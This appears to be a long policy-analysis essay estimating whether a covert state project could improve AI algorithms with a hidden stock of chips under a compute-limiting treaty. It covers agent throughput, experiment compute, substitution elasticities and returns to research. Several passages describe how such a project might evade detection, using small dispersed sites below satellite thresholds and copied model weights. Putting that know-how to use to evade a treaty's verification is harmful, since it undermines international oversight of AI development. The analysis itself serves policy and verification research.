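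This number depends heavily on hidden reasoning. Many current models write long chains of reasoning before they act, which users often never see but the chips still have to generate. If a model writes ten times as much before each step, an agent generating tokens at a fixed speed takes about ten times as long to finish its work, so the same chips do about a tenth as much research. The tenfold range in GPT-5's tokens per task therefore matters as much to the result as a tenfold range in the number of chips.

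These counts also apply only to work the model can do. Epoch AI says its 7 million digital workers could not take over 7 million jobs. Chan and colleagues' estimate assumes AI that does research as well as a human expert and costs about as much to run as today's systems. Such AI does not exist yet. Even if it did, many agents might duplicate each other's work, and Chan and colleagues note that a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

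Still, a project could have enough agents to waste most of them. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier AI companies together employ about 10,000 people, many of whom are not researchers. A hidden stock of 10,000 H100-equivalents would supply nearly as many digital workers even at the low end of Epoch AI's interval. A covert project is therefore more likely to be short of good ideas, or of chips to test them, than of agents.

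### Why agents can run at small sites

Agents are easier to spread over many sites than a pretraining run because pretraining needs very fast links between all the chips. The chips all work on the same weights, and at each step they must combine their corrections to the whole model before any of them can continue. For a model of DeepSeek's size, with 671 billion weights, that means exchanging hundreds of gigabytes per step, even at one byte per weight, and a step may last only seconds.

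Running agents does not change the model's weights, so each group of chips can hold its own copy of the model and serve its own agents. The groups only need to exchange text, such as instructions, code and results. A site with 96 H100s, working at DeepSeek's speed, would write about 100,000 tokens per second and read about 370,000. At roughly four bytes per token, the total is about 15 megabits per second, which a household broadband connection could carry. Most of an agent's text would not need to leave the site.

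A site cannot be arbitrarily small, however. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes even when each weight is compressed to four bits, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight H100s could hold the model but would have little room left for the agents' stored notes. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains why one server is also inefficient. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, but different requests use different parts of the model, so a server handling many requests together may have to load nearly all the weights. This is efficient only if the loading is shared across a large number of requests, and serving so many takes more memory than one server has.

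SGLang Team ran the model efficiently on 96 chips, or about a dozen servers. A site that size would draw about 0.1 megawatts, far too little for satellites to find it reliably. A stock of 10,000 H100-equivalents would fill about 100 such sites, and 500,000 would fill more than 5,000. At some point, having so many buildings, technicians and deliveries becomes riskier than having a few larger sites, so a state would probably choose something in between.

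### Where the starting model comes from

A covert project could run its agents on a copy of the best model the state already has, rather than training a new one. The compressed weights of Kimi K2.6 would fit on a portable drive, so moving them from a declared data centre to a hidden one would be easier than moving chips. MIRI's draft treaty leaves existing models in use, so the state would have a legitimate reason to keep the original.

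A state without a leading AI company could start from open-weight models, which anyone can download. These are usually somewhat behind the best closed models. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI put the lag at four months, in an analysis that Chan and colleagues cite. Another comparison from the same month suggests a longer lag. Kimi K2.6, then the best open model on Epoch AI's index of general ability, scored 152, close to what GPT-5 scored in August 2025. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 8 points higher, a gain that had taken OpenAI about eight months.

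Chan and colleagues report that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. At that rate, an open model four months behind the best closed model would manage tasks about 40 percent as long, and one eight months behind about 16 percent as long. This is a real handicap, but if negotiations took four months longer, the open models available at signing would be about as good as today's best closed ones.

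If a treaty stopped larger training runs, a secret project would start with a model about as good as the best ones that existed when the treaty took effect. The project could train its copy further for research, but it would not have a better model until it made one itself. How well those existing models can do research therefore matters as much as the number of hidden chips. A few thousand chips running models that do research well could be dangerous, possibly more so than a million running models that barely can.

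### What the AI companies report

The companies that build the leading models have the most direct evidence of how well those models do AI research, and they choose what to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", its term for AI that completes clearly specified pieces of research under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an agent's running time) for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices.

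OpenAI also found that its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 for both shorter and longer tasks. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, a human had to intervene at least once. That figure leaves out failed tasks, so the share of all such tasks that agents finished alone was even further below half. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set research priorities and chose which ideas to pursue. OpenAI used an AI system to judge success and excluded tasks whose outcome was unclear.

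Anthropic published its own measure the same month, using a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part in a piece of work, to AL5, where AI does it alone. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had reached AL4 for 26 percent of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, meaning AI at least collaborated closely with people, but none was at AL5.

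Anthropic derived these percentages from Slack messages and other internal documents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. The percentages also don't measure how good the research was, since AI could lead a quarter of a project's work while people still supplied every important idea.

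In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Based on the table above, serving that many agents with a model like Kimi K2.6 would take about 600 H100-equivalents with DeepSeek's throughput, about 1,600 with 25,000-token inputs and about 19,000 with 128,000-token inputs. A larger model would need several times more. So a covert project with a few tens of thousands of chips could probably run as many agents as a leading AI company had working on that platform, but it would have fewer experienced people to direct them.

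### Tests by outsiders

The nonprofit METR measures AI ability by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks a model can complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. On another test, reproducing the results of published papers, models went from about 20 percent success in 2024 to nearly the maximum score fifteen months later. Both tests use tasks whose answers are already known, so they are better evidence that a model can carry out research than that it can decide what research to do.

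Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested that second ability in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave an agent the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agent could not have looked up the findings or learned them in training. They asked it to write a paper on each question good enough for such a conference. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers.

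The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each of two questions, it had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and separate funds for experiments on rented chips. It could search the web, give work to other agents and ask AI reviewers for criticism. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data that no longer resemble its training data.

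Both authors rejected the agent's work. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas received a 2 and the other a 1. They criticised badly chosen data, conclusions that did not follow from the experiments, and writing that was hard to understand. But they found a few minor results interesting and noted that the agent's early ideas resembled their own.

The agent did all the engineering. It searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and assembled complete papers. The researchers stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that controlled the agent, handle logistics, extend the deadline and ask for a clearer rewrite. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agent to get stuck on errors it could not fix.

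The failures came from poor judgement about what to try and when to stop. In the study of personas, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In both studies, it dropped its most ambitious ideas within ten hours after small, weak experiments. AI reviewers found many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agent added caveats instead of redesigning the work. It finished both projects after spending less than half of its budget for running the model.

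This pattern would hurt a covert project. Giving such an agent more chips might not help, because it did not use the resources it already had. Running thousands of copies might help somewhat, since some copies could try ideas that others had dropped. But if the copies all tend to give up too early in the same way, the benefit would grow more slowly than the number of copies.

The study covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects using a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with its own software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They planned further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but Chan and colleagues note that it still fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced people can solve in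 hours or days.

### Measurable goals and open-ended questions

AI agents look much better when they have a score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues list several such results, including one in which agents beat the human baseline at training a small language model as quickly as possible. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that Anthropic's models now outperform people at speeding up AI training when both have the same limited time. It also describes an experiment on an open AI safety problem in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97 percent improvement in five to seven days, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers.

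IFP calls the safety experiment open-ended because the models had to propose and test their own hypotheses. Kirgis and colleagues, who appear to be describing the same experiment, group it with tasks that a computer can score. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the agents chose their own methods but could check at any moment whether a method had worked. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and the human sample was only two people.

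The distinction matters because a covert project has a measurable goal, which is to train a model of a given ability with less compute. An agent can change the training method, run a small test and see whether the score improved. Agents could make many modest improvements this way without good judgement about open-ended questions. It is less clear whether they could find an improvement as large as the transformer, which cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. An idea like that may look worse than existing methods in its first small tests, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study tended to abandon ideas at that point.

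Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the progress at leading AI companies comes from each kind of work. The overall pace of progress does not settle the question either. IFP reports that Anthropic's tests show faster progress since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. If agents were already making large discoveries, both measures should eventually show an acceleration.

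A state could also pair agents with human scientists, who would choose the questions while the agents wrote the code, ran the tests and searched for small improvements. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their own work in roughly this way. If a project employed 500 researchers and each used as many agents as OpenAI's researchers do, about 520 agents would be running at any time. About 330 H100-equivalents could serve them with inputs of 128,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,000 if the model were much larger than Kimi K2.6. A project with 20,000 hidden chips could then use most of them for experiments.

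## Why research also needs chips for experiments

To find out whether a change to a training method helps, AI agents have to train models with it. Even a simple test takes two training runs, one with the old method and one with the change, to compare how well the resulting models predict text they weren't trained on. Researchers often repeat the comparison at several model sizes to see whether the advantage grows or shrinks. These tests use chips that could otherwise run agents, so a covert project has to divide its hidden chips between agents and experiments. If better thinking by the agents can replace most of the tests, a small stock of chips may be enough. If it can't, thousands of extra agents would spend their time waiting for results.

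### How far labour can replace compute

Economists describe this trade-off with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. One common form assumes a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is effective research effort, K is experiment compute, and L is research labour from people or agents. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and extra labour can keep making up for scarce compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits the result however much of the other a laboratory has. When σ is exactly 1, the formula reduces to K^γ × L^(1−γ).

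Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of each input and a γ of 0.5, so that F is 1. Agents then raise its labour to 100 units while experiment compute stays the same. With σ at 2.58, ρ is about 0.61, and 100^0.61 is about 17. The average of 1 and 17 is about 9, and raising that to the power 1/0.61 gives 35, so the laboratory does 35 times as much effective research. With σ at 0.1, ρ is −9, and 100^−9 is practically zero. F then becomes 0.5^(−1/9), or about 1.08, which is a gain of 8 percent, and a millionfold rise in labour would give practically the same gain.

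| Elasticity (σ) | Effective research after a hundredfold rise in labour |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 1.08 times |

The elasticity also determines how a project should divide its chips. If S chips run agents, K chips run experiments, and each agent chip supplies a units of labour, research effort is highest when

S/K = ((1 − γ)/γ)^σ × a^(σ − 1)

If better software lets each chip run ten times as many agents, the project should change how it divides its chips. With σ at 2.58, it should raise its ratio of agent chips to experiment chips about 38-fold, because each agent chip now does much more thinking. With σ at 0.1, it should cut the ratio to about an eighth of its previous value, because its agents were already short of experiments and it now needs fewer chips to run the same number of agents.

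### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at leading AI companies. They collected yearly data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations. Their method infers σ from what the companies bought. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute, and the strength of that response reveals the elasticity:

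ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute and the company responds by using four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI did no research labour before 2025, so H includes only people. They gave each company its own constant so that lasting differences between companies would not distort the result.

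Some of the data are rough. The headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu took wages from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts where they could, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They used cloud rental rates as the price of compute. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they divided Epoch AI's estimates of each company's training compute by three, because The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024.

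This baseline model gave σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If that estimate is right, compute and labour are strong substitutes, and a covert project with many agents could manage with few experiments.

Whitfill and Wu then considered an objection. The baseline treats a given amount of research compute as equally useful in 2014 and 2024, although the largest models grew enormously in between. If researchers have to test ideas near the size of the largest models, a company whose largest run grows tenfold needs ten times the research compute to do the same number of useful experiments. So they replaced experiment compute in the formula with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

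E = x × K_res / K_train

K_res is research compute and K_train is training compute. The factor x measures the benefit of extrapolating from small tests, so if results at a thousandth of frontier size carry over reliably, x is 1,000. This frontier-experiments model gave an elasticity (σ) of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. An elasticity cannot be negative in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more agents would add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments grew with them.

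The models disagree because they use different prices for testing. When one input becomes relatively expensive, a buyer spends a smaller share of its budget on it if the inputs are substitutes, and a larger share if they are complements. Over the decade, the companies' spending shifted away from wages and towards compute. The baseline model uses the price of a FLOP. Wages rose sharply relative to that price while labour's share of spending fell, so the inputs look like substitutes. The frontier-experiments model uses the price of one near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper. The share spent on experiments rose anyway, so the inputs look like complements.

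Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods:

| Sample or method | Baseline σ | Frontier-experiments σ |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

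They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which is true of the frontier-experiments estimates, all of which stay near or below zero. The baseline estimate is less stable. Calculating compute prices differently moves it to 0.89, just below 1, which would make compute and labour complements. In the worked example above, that would reduce the benefit of a hundredfold rise in labour from 35 times to about 7 times. The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it is compatible with an elasticity of 1.

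A deeper problem with the frontier-experiments estimate is that Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute for every company and year. The ratio K_res/K_train therefore never changes, and neither does the number of near-frontier experiments. They acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for that reason. It contains no independent evidence about experiments and instead reflects how headcounts moved with wages, compute prices and the size of training runs.

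The same assumption weakens an argument for the frontier-experiments model. Whitfill and Wu reason that if the baseline were correct, adding training compute to the regression should leave its estimate unchanged, and they find that the estimate collapses. But they calculate research compute by dividing training compute by three, so the added variable is already part of the quantity they are trying to explain. Adding it would probably shift the estimate even if the baseline were correct. The assumption also helps explain why the frontier-experiments model fits the data so closely, accounting for 98 percent of the variation compared with 86 percent for the baseline.

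Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials to measure the elasticity directly instead of inferring it from corporate budgets. A trial could give some researchers more compute or more help from AI than others, and compare what they achieve. But a trial at the scale of the largest training runs would be extremely expensive.

Chan and colleagues think the evidence on compute bottlenecks is mixed, and ask governments to make companies report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose employers already have these figures, co-wrote the paper. It also lists ways around a bottleneck. Researchers might extrapolate better from small tests, make experiments more efficient, choose approaches that need less compute, or find algorithms whose benefits they can establish without experiments.

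### What it cost to test past discoveries

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) looked at the size of the experiments behind 36 past improvements to pretraining. Barnett works at MIRI, whose draft treaty depends on limits to compute, and wanted to know whether such limits would also slow research on algorithms.

Barnett started from Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open models whose developers published detailed accounts of their training, and listed the innovations used in them and their predecessors. This excluded widely cited ideas that the developers had not used. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the original paper's experiments, and recorded how much hardware the researchers had used when they disclosed it. The table gives some of the totals, with the time that one H100-equivalent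 would need at half speed.

| Innovation | Year | FLOP | Time on one H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | about a day |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute a transformer's central operation | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | two weeks |
| Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule for balancing model size and data | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | 6.6 years |
| Multi-head latent attention, which shrinks the data a model stores about its input | 2024 | 1.56 × 10^23 | 10 years |
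| Multi-token prediction, training a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.85 × 10^23 | 24 years |

The transformer, which Ho and colleagues credit with a sevenfold efficiency gain, required about a day of computing on one modern chip. Barnett found that about half of the innovations would still have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, or under a cap of eight H100s per researcher or company. Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

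Under MIRI's draft treaty, a training run above 10^22 FLOP would need approval, and one that reached 10^24 would be banned. Of the 36 innovations, 24 took less than 10^22 FLOP in total, and none reached 10^24. These totals combine all the runs in a paper, so the individual runs were smaller. The whole catalogue adds up to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 94 chip-years. A hidden stock of 20,000 H100-equivalents could perform that many operations in less than two days.

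Nine of the innovations needed a lot of hardware but almost no computation. Most of these were methods for making many chips work together or for using their memory better. Since such a method produces the same mathematical result as the old one, researchers only need to run it briefly to check that it is faster. The largest test used the equivalent of about 480 H100s, which would draw about half a megawatt, far below the 10 megawatts at which satellites can reliably recognise a data centre. A covert project that planned to do its final training on about a hundred chips could do without many of these methods and test the rest on those same chips.

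However, these totals leave out most of the compute that research uses. Barnett counted only the experiments reported in papers, which omits failed ideas and early exploration. The totals also don't include the earlier research that each innovation built on, or other groups' later tests of whether it still helped in bigger models. They exclude improvements that closed companies such as OpenAI and Google kept to themselves, and any improvements to post-training. Barnett therefore calls the figures a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. But the discoveries could possibly have been made with less compute than this, because researchers who had less might have designed smaller experiments or stopped unpromising ones sooner.

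If laboratories used 50 times as much compute on unpublished work as on the published experiments, the total for the catalogue would be about 4,800 chip-years. A stock of 20,000 chips could still supply that in three months. At 100 times, the total would be about 9,500 chip-years, roughly 1.5 times the compute of the illustrative 10^26 FLOP run that the covert project is trying to avoid. Nobody has published the real ratio. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers to find out.

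The catalogue also cannot show how much efficiency a project gains from a given amount of experiment compute, because Barnett did not estimate the value of each innovation. Innovations vary widely in value. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI agent whose improvements cut the time to train a language model by 1 percent. A hundredfold gain would take about 460 successive improvements of that size, so a project might need many discoveries or a few much larger ones.

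Experiments have also been getting larger. Barnett found that, among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount of computation, the FLOP used grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and the hardware by a factor of 2.1. Compute per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips alone do not explain the growth. If the trend continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. DeepSeek's test of its own version of multi-token prediction used 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, about 6 percent of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

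This growth could mean that experiments had to keep up with frontier models, but there are other possible explanations. Barnett found that researchers with more hardware used more FLOP, and people with thousands of chips have little reason to keep their tests small. Researchers may also have made the easy discoveries first, when tiny tests were enough to reveal them. The trend also comes from a period when compute was becoming more plentiful, whereas a covert project would have a fixed stock of chips and a strong reason to economise.

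Epoch AI sees an advantage in this kind of scarcity. Companies with little compute have to be efficient, and some try risky ideas that larger companies avoid because their failed training runs would cost much more. One of Epoch AI's examples is DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention. But Epoch AI also notes that testing whether an algorithm still works at scale often takes a lot of compute. DeepSeek's tests of multi-head latent attention took about 10 chip-years before the company used it in a full-sized model.

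### How AI companies divide their compute

Frontier AI companies spend far more on exploration than on the training runs that produce their models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

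| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (Q4 2024 to Q3 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (H2 2024 to H1 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the money paid for experiments, model-generated data, basic research, and models the companies never released. Denain and Wu warn that these are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, because jobs fail and researchers have to find out why, so their share of actual FLOP would be lower.

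Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy what has worked for others. MiniMax fits that expectation and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies with wide error margins are weak evidence either way. When the treaty began, a covert project would be like a company behind the frontier, able to use everything the leading companies had published and anything its own state's companies knew. After that, it would have no leader to copy and would be looking for methods that nobody had found.

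These figures also bear on the assumption that research compute is a third of training compute. Epoch AI traces that ratio to reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1 billion on research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts actual research spending at $2 billion, and notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two categories. The final runs of released models cost only about $500 million, so most of the $3 billion must have gone to other work, yet Whitfill and Wu applied the ratio to the compute used by released models. On Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on everything else as on final runs, so the assumed level of research compute may be too low by a factor of up to 27. An error that was the same every year would not change the estimates of σ, because the constant in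 the regression absorbs it. If the ratio changed over the decade, the estimates could be too high or too low.

Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing provides more recent figures, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving customers took at most 27 percent, and the outlet estimates that at least 66 percent went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. In the first half of 2025, these uses took about half of a much smaller total. Anthropic has not disclosed how the 66 percent is split among final runs, experiments and running agents, which is the split that matters for estimating σ.

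A rough calculation suggests that agents use a small part of Anthropic's computing power. As estimated earlier, the 30,000 agents on its most-used internal platform in August 2026 would need at most about 19,000 H100-equivalents if they ran on a model like Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates Anthropic's total at the end of 2025 at more than a million H100-equivalents. Even if Anthropic's own models needed five times as many chips as Kimi K2.6, those agents would use less than 10 percent of that total. Anthropic apparently finds it worthwhile to keep far more chips for training and testing than for running these agents. But this could change as agents improve, and the calculation leaves out agents running elsewhere in the company.

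A hidden stock of 20,000 chips would be small beside these budgets. At about $2 an hour for an H100, OpenAI's $5 billion would have rented around 285,000 of them for all of 2024, and 20,000 is 7 percent of that. The AI Futures Project's median estimate for 2029, 1.5 million H100-equivalents, is roughly as large as OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI puts at 1.74 million. A covert project with 1.5 million could run experiments on the scale of today's leading companies, while one with 20,000 could run only much smaller ones.

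### What a hidden stock could test

Suppose a project has 20,000 H100-equivalents and keeps half of them for experiments. The other half is plenty for running agents if a few hundred scientists direct the work. The project then has 10,000 chip-years of compute for experiments each year, and the number of tests it can run depends on how large each one has to be.

| Size of each test | FLOP | Chip-years per test | Tests per year |
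|---|---|---|---|
| The full forbidden run | 10^26 | 6,300 | 1.6 |
| A tenth | 10^25 | 630 | 16 |
| A hundredth | 10^24 | 63 | 160 |
| A thousandth | 10^23 | 6.3 | 1,600 |
| Half of Barnett's innovations took less than this in total | 10^21 | 0.06 | 160,000 |

A full-size test would defeat the purpose, since it would train the model that the project is trying to match with less compute. Ten tests at a tenth of full size would use as much compute as the forbidden run. In general, n tests at a fraction f of full size use n × f times the compute of the full run. Research therefore saves compute only if n × f is below 1, and the limit is somewhat lower once the compute for the project's agents and final training is included. If finding a hundredfold gain took 500 tests, the average test would have to use less than a five-hundredth of the full run's compute, or about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. For each of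 the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue except one, the published experiments used less than that in total.

As a covert project's algorithms improved, its full-size experiments would take less compute, because its target is fixed. After a tenfold efficiency gain, the training run that reaches the target takes 10^25 FLOP, and a full-size test of the next idea takes a tenth of the compute it did at the start. After a hundredfold gain, it takes a hundredth. An AI company usually uses better algorithms to train a stronger model, so its largest runs do not shrink. Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiments model reflects this by tying the size of a useful experiment to the company's current training runs. If near-frontier experiments are necessary, the hardest part for a small project would be finding the first large improvements.

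Even if research used more total compute than a direct run, a state might prefer it because the tests can run on separate clusters. A test of 10^23 FLOP takes 76 chips for a month, and a test of 10^24 FLOP takes 760. Either cluster would fit in a building that draws less than a megawatt, whereas the direct run needs 12,700 chips working together for six months. Near-frontier tests remove most of this advantage, because a single test of 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 7,600 chips for a month, which is close to the scale at which the direct run becomes easy to detect.

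There is better evidence that small experiments are enough to find good ideas than that they are enough to confirm them. Many useful innovations first appeared in tiny tests, but companies still use most of their research compute on something other than final runs, and part of it goes to larger checks. A sensible project would therefore screen many ideas in small tests and repeat only the best ones at a larger size. It could run 1,000 tests of 10^22 FLOP and repeat the 20 most promising at 10^24 FLOP for about 1,900 chip-years, less than a third of the compute for the forbidden run. With 10,000 chips for experiments, that would take about ten weeks, plus any delay from waiting for one result before designing the next test. The plan works only if the small tests rank the best ideas near the top and an advantage at 10^24 FLOP usually carries over to the final run.

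## Whether AI-made discoveries speed up the next ones

When a test succeeds, a covert project can use the better algorithm to reduce the compute its final training run needs and to improve its own agents, which then look for the next improvement. This feedback loop needs no new chips. If each discovery made the next one come sooner, a small hidden stock of chips could achieve a great deal. But ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, so the loop could also slow down.

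### The loop on a fixed number of chips

Better inference methods cut the compute needed for each token, so the same chips can run more agents as soon as the project installs the new software. Better training methods let the same chips produce a more capable model, but the project has to train that model first, and Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more. Repeatedly post-training the same model might shorten the wait.

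Economists describe the loop with a formula they first used for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of the algorithms and E is the amount of research labour. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. If agents do all the research, and doubling efficiency doubles the effective number of agents, then E grows in proportion to A. Whether progress speeds up or slows down then depends on r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles.

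Suppose β is 1, so that each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much useful research as the one before. If r is 1.4, a doubled workforce does 2^1.4, or about 2.6, times as much useful research each month, and the next doubling takes 24 percent less time. If r is 0.7, the doubled workforce does about 1.6 times as much, and the next doubling takes 23 percent more time. The table shows the months needed for successive doublings when the first takes 4.5 months, the recent pace that Chan and colleagues use for training efficiency.

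| Returns (r) | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 7th | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 16 |
| 1.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 8.4 | 15.7 | 64 |

Seven doublings multiply efficiency by 128, slightly more than the hundredfold gain needed to cut a training run from 10^26 FLOP to 10^24. Returns to research determine whether later doublings come faster or slower, but not how long the first one takes. A covert project would probably take longer to reach its first doubling than the field's 4.5 months, because it has far fewer chips for experiments.

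### Estimates of the returns

Chan and colleagues, including the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, think diminishing returns would probably not prevent an "intelligence explosion", their term for AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less. They rely on central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed at those levels after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, they calculate that AI would be advancing ten times faster than now within about a year and a half.

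That calculation depends on some generous numbers. The average λ in the three areas is 1.40, so doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Economists usually assume it less than doubles the pace, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 1 and the same returns, reaching the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. The 4.5-month starting pace is also about twice as fast as the older estimate of threefold a year. Starting from that older rate, with λ still at 1.40, the tenfold speed-up would take about 29 months.

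The estimates of r come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers to approximate research labour and compared its growth with the growth in efficiency. The 90 percent intervals are wide, from 1.1 to 3.2 for language models, 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision and 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning. They warn that counting papers in one area misses ideas borrowed from others. For example, residual connections, a standard part of language models, owe a lot to work on computer vision.

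They also estimated r from OpenAI's spending and staff since late 2022. Each year, efficiency roughly tripled, while OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold. Weighting compute at two-thirds, its approximate share of research spending, gives an r of about 0.96.

For a covert project, it matters more that all these estimates come from a period when experiment compute was growing quickly. If compute stops growing and only the number of agents rises, research effort rises more slowly. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if labour contributes a third of research effort, the effective returns are a third of the estimates. That puts every central estimate below 1. An r of 1.4 becomes 0.47, and the seven doublings in the table take about ten years instead of 16 months.

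This calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting estimates. A higher elasticity would reduce the penalty, and one near zero would make extra agents almost useless, whatever the value of r.

A covert project has an advantage that is missing from these models of AI companies. Its target is fixed, so each efficiency gain reduces the compute its large tests need, and the same chips can run more of them. If efficiency gains doubled both inputs to research, the number of agents and the number of useful tests, the full value of r would apply. I think this describes the covert project better than the threefold penalty does, provided that the discoveries improve inference as well as training. If they improved only training, the project could run more experiments but not more agents.

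### How strong the loop is now

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that doing so would depend on having enough compute. But the feedback loop, in which AI-made discoveries speed up later ones, could become self-sustaining before AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked how strong this loop would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without additional people or chips.

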